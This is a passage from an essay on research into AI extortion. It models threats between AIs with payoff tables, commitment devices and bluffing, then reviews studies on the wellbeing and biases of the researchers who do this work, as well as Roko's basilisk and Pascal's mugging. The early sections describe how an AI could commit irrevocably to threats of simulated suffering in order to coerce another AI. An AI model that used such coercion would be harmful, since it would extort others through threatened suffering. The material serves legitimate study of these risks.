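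That comparison included only 38 students, and later work made the advantage look much narrower. De Bock, Deprez and colleagues repeated the experiment in Belgium (*Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, 2011) and got almost the same result for the children's game. But they added a second test about slices of pizza, and the students who had learned from cups did better on it, 84% to 73%. Each kind of example seemed to prepare students for problems that resembled it.

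The problem may have been the cups themselves. One element in the system works like zero, leaving any other element unchanged. Kaminski and colleagues used a full cup for this element, so two full cups combined to make one full cup. Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing “Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”*, used an empty cup instead and gave every task a similar background story. With 38 Swiss students in each group, those who learned from cups scored 73% on the children's game and those who learned from shapes scored 78%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. While learning the rules, the cup group scored 95% and the shape group 70%. Because the experiment changed both the cup and the background stories, Trninic and colleagues could not tell how much the empty cup contributed.

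Some examples of extortion can mislead. A kidnapper with one hostage loses all bargaining power by killing the hostage, so someone who learned about threats from kidnappings might expect extorters to be reluctant to follow through. But an AI that could create new victims at will could carry out a threat and keep its bargaining power. A dull example with the right structure, such as one about burning money, would teach more than a gripping one with the wrong structure. For the same reason, researchers could test surrogate goals on language models with stories about restaurants and rumours.

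### One threat in four stages

Starting with almost no detail and adding it gradually can show how much an analysis needs. In an example with invented numbers, one AI demands 20 units of computing power from another and threatens to do something the other would hate. Carrying out the threat would use 5 units of the extorter's own computing power, and the target would consider that as bad as losing 100 units.

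| What happens | Extorter | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target pays | +20 | −20 |
| Target refuses, extorter follows through | −5 | −100 |
| Target refuses, extorter does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Based on this table alone, the extorter is in the same position as Alice with her button. It would gain nothing by carrying out its threat, so the target should refuse and the extorter should not bother making it.

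Adding a commitment device changes the prediction from no threat to successful extortion, even though every number in the table stays the same. Before making its demand, the extorter hands the job of carrying out the threat to a program that nobody can stop, and shows the program to the target. The target now loses 100 if it refuses and 20 if it pays, so it pays.

A researcher who wrote only "the extorter is committed" would miss small facts about the program that matter a great deal. The program only has to work more than one time in five for the target to do better by paying. But if the extorter can switch it off, the target can expect the extorter to do so after a refusal, and the threat fails again. If the program sometimes mistakes payment for refusal, the target may suffer the consequences even after giving in.

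The third stage is to add what each side knows. Suppose the target can also bind itself, by adopting a policy of refusal that it cannot later abandon. The outcome then depends on who finds out about whose commitment first:

| Who learns what | Result | Extorter | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extorter learns of the target's policy before starting its program | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target learns of the program before adopting its policy | Target pays | +20 | −20 |
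| Each commits before learning about the other | The program carries out the threat | −5 | −100 |

If the program makes no mistakes, this is the first stage at which anyone carries out the threat, even though both sides would have preferred any other outcome. If the main aim is to prevent suffering, this is the most important change so far. It suggests giving the two AIs a way to check each other's commitments before making their own.

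The target might also be unable to tell whether the program is real. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it is, it expects to lose 10 by refusing and 20 by paying, so it refuses, and sometimes the program turns out to be real. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that each side wants to look determined whatever its real policy is, so displays of determination don't settle whether the program is real. The target should consider how strong the evidence is, for example whether a bluffer could have produced it just as easily.

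The analysis so far has not specified the threatened act. Suppose it is to create a million simulated minds and make them suffer for a year. This threat is empty unless the target cares about simulated minds, however firmly the extorter has committed to carrying it out. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* imagines someone threatening the president of the United States with the torture of a vast number of simulated beings. The president would think the person was crazy and get back to work, so for a target like that, the 100 in the table should be zero.

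If a target that does care about the victims considers their suffering as bad as losing 1,000 units, it should pay whenever the chance of follow-through is above 2%, rather than 20% as before. Taking the victims more seriously therefore makes the target easier to extort. This matters to anyone designing a compassionate AI, but they can work it out using only the size of the number.

### Does it matter what the suffering is like?

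The severity of the threatened harm can reverse a researcher's advice. Suppose an AI that always pays would attract 100 threats, and that in one case the program would mistake payment for refusal and carry out the threat anyway. An AI known to refuse would attract only 10 threats, from extorters who had committed themselves before learning that it refuses, and all 10 would be carried out. Each payment costs 20 units, as before.

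| Policy | Payments | Threats carried out | Total loss if each counts as 100 | Total loss if each counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 100 | 1 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Refusing is better if each threat carried out counts as less than about 222 units, and paying is better if it counts as more. Somebody has to decide whether a million minds suffering for a year counts as more or less than that. They can't use the payoff table to decide, because the value of that harm is one of its inputs.

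The best argument for thinking about what the victims' suffering would be like is that it could correct a researcher's judgement of how bad that suffering would be. A researcher who knows the victims only as a number may choose a convenient figure for the harm and treat terrible suffering as interchangeable with lost computing power. Judging the severity of the suffering also affects how much of a career or budget to devote to extortion when other risks need attention.

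But the number of victims, how long the suffering lasts and a rough comparison with familiar kinds of pain would often be enough to make the judgement. If every plausible estimate were above 1,000, more detail would not change the choice between paying and refusing. More detail could matter if the estimates ran from 150 to 300, but imagining a scene is a poor way to tell 200 from 250, and vividness can bias judgement as well as inform it.

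Many comparisons don't depend on severity. If one safeguard would prevent six out of ten threats from being carried out and another would prevent three, and they cost the same and have no other effects, the first is better however bad the suffering would be. A group could therefore ask one or two people to judge severity and give everyone else a range of estimates. The others would need to know how the range was chosen, since a mistake in it could reverse their advice, but they wouldn't need to read the same descriptions of suffering.

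Some questions about the suffering are about the structure of the threat. If the suffering would last a year and could be stopped at any time, the target could refuse at first and give in a month later. The extorter could also use that first month as proof that it was serious, and then demand more. The original table can't represent this because it treats carrying out the threat as a single event. A researcher would notice the omission by asking how long the threatened act takes and whether anyone can interrupt it, without asking what the suffering would feel like.

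## What the work does to researchers' wellbeing

Nobody seems to have published a study of how research on AI extortion affects the people who do it, so the direct evidence is a few anecdotes.

### Nightmares, newcomers and people who stayed away

The earliest report of harm is second-hand. Roko wrote in his 2010 post that the idea had severely worried one person at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, to the point of "terrible nightmares". The person wished to remain anonymous. Roko cited the case to show that people could take such a threat seriously enough to act on it, so he had no reason to mention anyone who wasn't worried by it.

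Later retellings turned this into a forum full of terrified people. Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the idea very seriously, and noticed that the outsiders who confidently described its victims didn't know any. The only evidence of widespread fear in the retellings was Yudkowsky's ban on the subject. But the ban made it awkward for frightened members to speak up, so the lack of reports from those years is only weak evidence that people were fine.

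Raemon's two estimates, of one frightened newcomer a month and roughly 100 unworried acquaintances, come from samples skewed in opposite directions. Moderators hear from people worried enough to register and write a post, and nobody knows how many others read about the basilisk without worrying. Raemon's acquaintances stayed in the community long enough to get to know him, while anyone the subject made miserable had a reason to leave, or to keep quiet about it in front of a moderator.

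Some people may avoid this work because it frightens them. When someone asked on LessWrong why so few people work on s-risks, one user answered that they had deep psychological trauma related to pain. Thinking about s-risks for long scared them, and they doubted they could think clearly about the subject. They guessed that a few alignment researchers stay away for similar reasons. If so, a survey of current extortion researchers would miss the people the work would have hurt most, and would make it look safer than it is. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect.

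The Center on Long-Term Risk employs people who do this research, so its warning about depression deserves some weight. But it gave the warning while explaining why people neglect s-risks in favour of more inspiring projects, and it did not say whether any of its staff had become depressed. Dawn Drescher has a more cheerful impression of the work but gives no figures to support it either.

A survey would provide only limited evidence because the field is so small. Suppose someone interviewed 20 extortion researchers and none reported serious distress. If the true rate were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting that result. The interviews could therefore rule out widespread distress without showing that the work was harmless.

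### Strain in the wider field

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-help website Clearer Thinking, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that his team had surveyed 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. The typical respondent reported six psychological difficulties. The most common were trouble switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Hopelessness or depression affected 29%, and fear of death 22%. About half said such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

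Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest, stay motivated and keep work within limits. People who are struggling may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. The results also do not report AI safety workers separately, let alone those who study extortion.

Ordinary working conditions, rather than the subject matter, could explain much of this. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people in AI safety have similarly insecure jobs, moving between fellowships that last a few months. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a participant in a summer residency at Constellation, an office shared by many AI safety organisations, reports seeing a fair amount of burnout there. That observation also doesn't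 show how much of the burnout came from the subject and how much from the job.

The right help depends on the cause of the distress. For example, a rule against imagining victims won't do much for a researcher who can't sleep because their contract ends in March.

### Researchers who study real suffering

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms, such as intrusive thoughts or nightmares, caused by exposure to other people's suffering. Psychologists have studied it mostly in carers and emergency workers. Bennett, Di Cara and Winstone (2025), in *Understanding and supporting the mental health and professional quality of life*, measured it in an anonymous online survey of 254 mental health researchers at British universities.

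The researchers' average score for secondary traumatic stress was 19 on a scale from 10 to 50. Under the usual scoring guide, anything up to 22 is low, but Bennett and colleagues point out that some frontline clinicians score no higher. A quarter of the researchers had used alcohol or drugs to cope with feelings about their work, and a fifth had taken sick leave. Two-thirds had experienced a mental health condition at some point, and 18% of those said that work had contributed to it.

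The most useful comparison for extortion researchers is between methods. Researchers who used qualitative methods, such as interviewing people about self-harm, scored about six points higher for secondary traumatic stress than those who worked only with numbers. This gap is substantial, since the scores were standardised with a standard deviation of ten points. It fits the idea that individual stories are more upsetting than payoffs in a table. But only 35 people worked solely with numbers, and the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between the groups. For example, people who are easily moved by individual stories may be more likely to choose to do interviews.

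Having had a mental health condition made about as much difference to distress scores as using qualitative methods. This gives some support to the LessWrong user who avoids s-risks, although respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the distress or the work came first. Early-career researchers did not score clearly higher than senior researchers.

Terrorism researchers see far worse material. In *Understanding the Trauma-Related Effects of Terrorist Propaganda on Researchers*, Lakomy and Bożek (2023) surveyed 95 of them who had published a book or a paper in a leading journal since 2015. More than a quarter had viewed over 10,000 pieces of propaganda, and 88% had seen scenes of death. 14% said such material always or often traumatised them, 42% said sometimes, 24% rarely and 20% never. Nearly three-quarters had dreamed about it at least once. Because the survey only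 included researchers with this publication record, it would have missed most of those who gave up early.

Lakomy and Bożek also ran an experiment that tracked eye movements and recorded bodily reactions such as skin conductance. Terrorism researchers watched propaganda, while a control group of researchers with no experience of such material watched ordinary internet content. When gore appeared, the terrorism researchers looked mainly at victims' faces, injuries and blood. Their bodily reactions were also less stable than the control group's. But the groups differed in experience and in what they watched, so the experiment can't show that the propaganda caused the difference. The eye-tracking result is easier to act on, because people can practise looking away from the worst part of an image.

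Extortion researchers don't have to view disturbing images, read case files or meet bereaved families, and nobody has yet suffered the harms they study. The trauma rates in the two surveys are therefore very weak evidence of how many of them will suffer. Their work may be harder in other ways. Someone who half-believes in acausal extortion may feel personally at risk, whereas a terrorism researcher is rarely the target of the threats in a video. A researcher trying to prevent a threat decades from now may also never learn whether the work helped, unlike a counsellor, who sometimes sees a client recover.

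### People who imagine harm for a living

AI red-teamers, who try to make models produce harmful output so that developers can fix the fault, do work closer to that of extortion researchers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that good red-teamers need an "antagonistic imagination", because they have to think up worst cases as well as read the model's responses. Extortion researchers do something similar when they ask which threat would work best against a compassionate AI.

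*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who spent more hours a week on harmful content tended to sleep worse. Only nine respondents did any red-teaming, too few for a reliable estimate of how common these problems are among red-teamers.

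The interviews suggested that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. This distress seemed to have little to do with seeing horrible things. One red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it allowed them to think, "I didn't come up with this." Someone who devises an unusually effective threat might feel the same unease, even if the victims are only variables in an equation.

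Knowing that the victims are imaginary may not prevent distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants had to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real, but they still showed physical signs of stress. Participants who communicated with her only by text showed weaker signs, but still stronger than at rest.

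This was a short-lived reaction to playing the part of someone who inflicts pain, which is very different from lasting harm. The experiment also suggests that written threats disturb people less than threats they can see and hear, which is another reason to leave out experiential detail. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, and argue mainly by analogy with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. They also mention a study by the AI company Anthropic in which red-teamers felt positive about the task.

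### Trying not to think about it

One of the three practices that people call compartmentalising is blocking out the victims while working, which depends on being able to suppress a thought. In *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (1987), Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students kept thinking of it. When they then spent five minutes deliberately thinking about the bear, they thought about it more often than students who had been free to think about it from the start, seemingly because suppression had primed them for the thought.

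Abramowitz, Tolin and Street combined the controlled studies in 2001 and found that this rebound was only small to moderate, though therapists often cite it as a reason not to suppress upsetting thoughts. In Wegner and colleagues' second experiment, students who could think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards.

Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson challenged the standard advice more directly in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023). During the Covid-19 pandemic, they trained 120 adults in 16 countries over three days. Participants listed fears about their futures and chose a reminder word for each. The 61 people in the main group looked at the reminder for a fear, acknowledged it, and stopped themselves from imagining the event, without switching to another thought. The other 59 did the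 same with neutral events.

The suppressed fears did not rebound. Participants remembered them less well and found them less vivid and less frightening. They also reported less anxiety and depression after the training, and the improvement in depression was still there three months later. Participants who were most anxious at the start benefited most.

Wegner's students had to keep a thought away for five minutes, which meant constantly checking whether it had come back. Mamat and Anderson's participants saw a reminder, recognised it, and stopped themselves from thinking any further about it for a few seconds at a time. A researcher who tries never to think about victims is doing what Wegner's students did. One who sees the word "victim" in a proof, notices a picture beginning to form and returns to the algebra is doing what Mamat and Anderson's participants did, and the 2023 results suggest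 that people can get better at this with practice.

Nobody has tested the training on people who fear acausal extortion. Its participants suppressed images of events they already knew they feared, and weren't trying to work out whether those events could happen. Someone who suspects that thinking about an AI is itself dangerous might treat every unwanted thought as a new disaster and start checking their thoughts, much as Wegner's students did.

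### Vague worry and concrete thought

Research on worry suggests that thinking about a frightening subject in general terms is not gentler than thinking about it in detail. Joachim Stöber and Thomas Borkovec (2002), in *Reduced concreteness of worry in generalized anxiety disorder*, compared how patients and other people described their main worries. The patients' descriptions were less concrete, and the difference disappeared after successful therapy. Borkovec thought that worrying in words brings some short-term relief by keeping upsetting images at a distance, but that the person never works out what they are afraid of or what they could do about it.

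The study can't show whether vagueness keeps people anxious or is only a symptom of anxiety. The psychologist Edward Watkins and colleagues tested the direction of cause in *Processing mode causally influences emotional reactivity* (2008). They had people practise thinking about everyday emotional situations, then gave them a test designed to make them fail. During the practice, some people thought about causes and meanings, and others about how each event unfolded. Failure upset the first group more. In a later trial, Watkins and colleagues taught concrete thinking to people with depression, who improved more than people receiving only usual care. Relaxation training reduced depression about as well, so concreteness may not have been the only thing that helped.

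This seems to clash with the survey of mental health researchers, where those who dealt with people's individual stories were more distressed. The difference may be that a thought can be concrete about how something would happen or about how it would feel. Watkins's kind of concreteness is closer to the first, which is structural detail. Emily Holmes and Andrew Mathews (2005), in *Mental imagery and emotion*, found that people became more anxious when they pictured unpleasant events than when they thought about the meaning of the same descriptions.

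For example, "What if some future AI makes everyone I love suffer?" is vague about the process and vivid about the outcome, which is probably the worst combination. A more specific and less vivid question is "Which system could make this threat, what would it need to know, and what would it gain by carrying it out?" A researcher can answer that, or at least find out which part nobody can answer yet. Modelling threats with payoffs and commitments may therefore be less upsetting than brooding on them in general terms, although nobody has compared the two.

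### Why reassurance wears off

Raemon describes a conversation that used to recur on LessWrong. A worried newcomer would post about acausal extortion, people would explain why it wouldn't work, and the newcomer would come back with an edge case that nobody had addressed. One reader of Raemon's post had been thinking about the subject for around ten months and had spent the previous few days reading page after page to confront the fear. Raemon had recommended Andrew Critch's theory of acausal normalcy as a calmer way to look at the subject, but it made things "a bit more scary" for this reader, who was now worried about having already thought in too much detail.

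Clinicians see the same pattern in people who are anxious about their health. Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick argued in 1986 that reassurance works like a compulsive ritual. It reduces anxiety for a while, and the relief teaches the person to seek reassurance again when the doubt returns. They based this on a small number of patients, but later experiments support parts of their argument. Olatunji and colleagues (2011) asked healthy students to take many extra health precautions every day for a week. The students became more anxious about their health than a comparison group who only recorded their precautions.

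Checking can also weaken confidence without improving accuracy. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had people repeatedly turn the rings of a virtual gas stove on and off and check them. These people remembered their last check as accurately as people who had been checking something else, but the memory was less vivid and they trusted it less. Repeatedly rereading the case against Roko's basilisk may similarly leave a reader less sure of understanding it, even though they understand it as well as before.

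Researchers can find it hard to tell when their checking has become compulsive, because looking for flaws in arguments is their job. A researcher looking for an edge case normally wants to know whether a safeguard works, and can hand the question to a colleague. When the checking is compulsive, the aim is to feel safe, and a good answer only moves the doubt to something else. One test is to write down beforehand what result would settle the question. If the researcher gets that result and the urge to check is just as strong, more analysis is unlikely to help.

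A commenter on Raemon's post objected that people who take the subject seriously will resent being told to move on without an argument. That is fair, and a newcomer deserves one clear explanation. The experiments suggest only that a fifth or sixth explanation will do less good than the first.

### Leaving the work at work

Organisational psychologists use the term "psychological detachment" for mentally switching off from a job during time off. Sabine Sonnentag and colleagues followed 309 human service employees for a year in *Staying well and engaged when demands are high* (2010). Those who switched off less were more emotionally exhausted a year later. When work demands were heavy, people who switched off well also developed fewer new physical complaints, such as headaches, than those who didn't.

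Johannes Wendsche and Andrea Lohmann-Haislah (2017) combined 91 studies with about 38,000 participants in *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work*. People who mentally switched off from work more slept better, felt less exhausted and did slightly better at their main tasks. They also tended to be less creative, which might matter in a field that depends on new ideas. Most of the studies measured detachment and wellbeing by questionnaire, and exhausted people may find it harder to switch off, so the benefit of detaching is probably smaller than the correlations imply.

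Trouble switching off was the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey, and the content workers in *AURA* rated disconnecting as their most useful way of coping. Telling people to stop thinking about work isn't much use by itself. In *Successfully leaving work at work* (2016), Brandon Smit asked employees to write down where, when and how they would finish whatever they had left undone that day. This helped people who were highly involved in their jobs to detach from the unfinished tasks. A researcher who leaves on Friday with an alarming result could write "Ask Priya to check the third step at 9.30 on Monday" and would have less reason to go over it in bed.

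### Protecting researchers

Bennett and colleagues asked mental health researchers which kinds of support they had received and which they wanted:

| Support | Had received it | Wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal wellbeing plan | 4% | 41% |
| Debrief at the end of a project | 11% | 35% |
| Regular one-to-one debriefs | 19% | 39% |
| Training on challenging topics | 24% | 48% |
| Limits on time spent on traumatic cases | 6% | 23% |
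| Clinical supervision | 13% | 23% |

The University of Bristol's *Do no harm*, a briefing based on the survey, recommends most of these measures, along with more stable jobs and a formal assessment of psychological risk before a project starts. But the fact that people want a measure doesn't show that it works. Researchers trained in reflective practice or in managing their own wellbeing got more satisfaction from their work, but their secondary traumatic stress was no lower than other researchers'.

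The other recommendations come largely from experience. For *Best practices for supporting researchers’ mental health in emotionally demanding research* (2025), Quinton, Shepherd and colleagues interviewed 26 people, most of whom had published guidance on the subject or led networks of researchers doing such work. The interviewees were chosen as experts in good practice, so the study can't show how common distress is or whether their methods work better than doing nothing. They wanted employers to tell applicants exactly what a job would expose them to, and to agree a wellness plan with each new researcher and review it regularly. Several objected to resilience training when it leaves individuals to cope with bad working conditions.

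Telling applicants what the work involves would take a team studying extortion little effort and would probably be worthwhile. The job advertisement could explain that most of the work is game theory, that some projects involve judging how bad a threatened harm would be, and that nobody has to take those projects. Someone with a history of trauma could then make an informed choice without having to tell anyone about that history. Managers could also rotate people between projects, as Pendse and colleagues suggest for red-teamers.

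A shared collection of dull example threats might serve the same purpose as the red-teamer's prepared prompts, since a researcher testing a bargaining rule could take a threat from it instead of inventing one. When someone needs to think like an extorter, techniques from acting may help. Pendse and colleagues describe "de-roling", in which actors do something after a performance to separate themselves from the character. They suggest that red-teamers use a different computer profile for adversarial work and talk with colleagues afterwards about how it felt. Nobody has tested whether this protects red-teamers.

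Lakomy and Bożek likewise advise terrorism researchers to keep the experience of viewing propaganda separate from their sense of who they are. They recommend breaks, less screen time, humour and an analytical mindset, but warn that no single method works for everyone. Of the 61 researchers in their survey who deliberately used a coping method, 26 were dissatisfied with how well it worked and 22 were satisfied.

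Talking to colleagues has somewhat better support. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which content moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services showed no clear difference. The services may still have helped, since people may seek professional help because they are already distressed. Secrecy limits how much support colleagues can give. If only five people may read a memo on extortion, each of them has only four colleagues to talk to about it. An organisation that restricts technical details can still make clear that staff may talk to a friend or therapist about how the work makes them feel.

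Raemon wrote for people who are already frightened, and he admits he doesn't know what works, since he has never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. He recommends turning to another interesting subject, sleeping, eating decent food, spending time with friends and exercising, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle. He expects talking to a friend about the fear to be more calming in person or by video than by text.

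Raemon suggests asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. He guesses that one of these needs treatment in more than 30% of cases where the fear has lasted over a month. He also expects therapy to help, though finding the right therapist may take several attempts. For people who can't manage therapy, he mentions self-help books on cognitive behavioural therapy. Some frightened readers hope to cure the fear by contributing to the theory of acausal trade. Raemon compares this urge to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning, and says acting on it is probably a good idea only once it has weakened.

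## What the work does to researchers' judgement

A researcher who isn't distressed by the work can still be badly wrong about how likely AI extortion is. Nobody has measured whether people who study the subject overestimate or underestimate that likelihood, and there are no past cases to check their estimates against. Most of the relevant experiments tested students on elections, diseases and causes of death.

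### Imagining makes an event seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes a study of 97 undergraduates just before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

In a second experiment, students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not predict a better record in ordinary matches. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined result, which made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easier to imagine, whether or not people have worked out what would cause it.

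Explaining why an event might happen can also make it seem more likely. Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain why the patient might later have done a particular thing, such as joining the Peace Corps. The participants then rated that event as more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was invented.

Derek Koehler argued in his review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), that people have to treat an event as true for a while to explain or imagine it. During that time they interpret the evidence to fit it and stop looking for alternatives, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards. One remedy is to have the same person explain a different outcome. A researcher who has spent a month explaining how a threat succeeds could spend a week explaining, just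 as carefully, why nobody ever makes the threat.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined catching the disease thought they were more likely to get it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

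*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a similar pattern in two experiments. Mock jurors took a defendant's claim of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

So the bias probably depends on how easy the scenario is to picture. An AI holding hostages is easy to picture, and may seem more likely than it is. It is hard to picture two superintelligences committing themselves to incompatible demands, and a researcher who tries and fails may wrongly conclude that this could never happen.

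Unlike the students, researchers also return to the same scenarios for months. Repeatedly imagining an event in one's own future makes it seem more plausible if the event is emotional, but not if it is neutral. However, the students had only a few minutes and little information, while a researcher who studies a threat closely may discover why it would fail.

### Five likely steps

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In the classic demonstration, from 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

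Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The typical answer was 0.14%. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the second scenario more convincing even though requiring both events made it less likely.

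The same thing can happen with a story about AI extortion. In this one, every step has an invented probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Two powerful AIs want incompatible things | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| One can do something the other would hate | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| It commits itself to doing so and makes a demand | 0.7 | 0.34 |
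| The other AI refuses | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| The first AI follows through | 0.7 | 0.17 |

A reader who agrees that each step is likely may conclude that the whole story is likely, when it has about one chance in six. This total is also very sensitive to the chance assigned to each step. It would be 0.59 if each step had a chance of 0.9, and 0.03 if each had a chance of 0.5.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an outcome seem too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that should raise his chances in the later ones. Similarly, an AI that has committed itself to a threat is more likely than usual to carry it out. The extortion calculation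 also covers only one route to disaster, and there may be others.

The Linda result is easy to reproduce, but the wording of the question matters. In Tversky and Kahneman's health survey problem, 65% of participants committed the fallacy when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. Researchers could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures an AI makes a threat, and in how many of those it carries the threat out.

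### Splitting a risk into parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a single category attributed 58% of deaths to them on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Unnatural causes actually accounted for less than a tenth of deaths, so splitting the category increased the students' overestimate.

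Tversky and Koehler's explanation was that people judge an event's probability from its description, and a longer description reminds them of more ways the event could happen. A researcher who asks colleagues for separate probabilities of threats by AIs, by governments using AIs and by criminals using AIs may therefore get a higher total than by asking about AI-assisted threats in general.

This effect is less dependable than the original experiments suggested. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples made no difference, and that listing unusual ones lowered people's estimates. If a survey's examples of extortion are bizarre enough, respondents may give a lower estimate for the whole category than they would have without examples.

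People also tend to underestimate possibilities that are left off a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several of the main branches, the share of failures people assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People who have never seen extortion on a list of AI risks may underestimate it in the same way.

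The Center on Long-Term Risk points to a related mistake, the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge a broad category to be less likely than one of its members. Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter (1993) described a sensitive student who wrote poetry, and many people thought she was more likely to be studying literature than a humanities subject. Similarly, someone might find a particular story about an AI blackmailer more believable than the general claim that AI could cause vast suffering.

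A simple check is to ask half a research group the broad question and the other half about each possibility on the list. If the first half answers 2% and the second half's answers add up to 6%, the group has no settled opinion to report. It should discuss which possibilities the first half forgot and which the second half exaggerated.

### When the outcome is frightening

Fear may make people care less about exact probabilities. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or to avoid a short, painful but harmless electric shock:

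| Chance of the outcome | Would pay to avoid losing $20 | Would pay to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the danger became 99 times as likely, the typical amount people would pay to avoid it rose eighteenfold if the danger was losing money, but by less than half if it was an electric shock. If the same is true of AI extortion, a researcher who is horrified by an outcome would react almost as strongly to a one-in-a-million chance of it as to a one-in-a-hundred chance, and so would have little feeling for the difference between a remote risk and a serious one.

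That extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence. All the choices were hypothetical. In another experiment in the same paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee found that most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants, did not find this reversal, though it did not repeat the experiment with shocks.

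Fear may not be the reason people neglect probabilities. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argued in *Valuing Money and Things* that people easily combine probabilities with sums of money but not with outcomes that have no number attached, whether or not those outcomes are emotional. If this is right, the payoff tables researchers already use may help them take probabilities into account.

### Pascal's mugging

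Even people who handle probabilities correctly can reach strange conclusions when the stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky's original example of Pascal's mugging, from 2007, is a case of extortion. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. Later versions usually replace the threat with a promise.

Suppose a man has $100 in his wallet and thinks there is one chance in a billion that a stranger will reward him for handing it over. If he decides by multiplying value by probability, he will pay whenever the promised reward is worth more than $100 billion to him. If he becomes more sceptical, the stranger can promise a larger reward. A person who reasons this way will pay anyone who promises enough, as often as they ask.

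Research on s-risks differs in important ways from the stranger's demand, although some people think that devoting money and careers to it because of a tiny chance of astronomical suffering is like paying him. Researchers can examine how threats work and may find reasons to lower their estimate of that chance, whereas the man has only the stranger's word, and a bigger promise gives him no new evidence. Paying a mugger also encourages more mugging, but funding research doesn't reward any extorter. Roko's basilisk is much closer to the original puzzle, because someone who complies with an imagined AI gives in to a threat without any evidence for it.

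The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* answers the objection by saying that s-risks are not that unlikely. It accepts that ignoring extremely small probabilities may be the only sane policy, though any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, feels arbitrary. It argues that there are many separate routes to vast suffering, so a proof that digital minds are impossible would not rule out factory farming on a cosmic scale. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all produced enormous suffering. New technology keeps adding ways to cause harm, and a future population could be far larger than today's.

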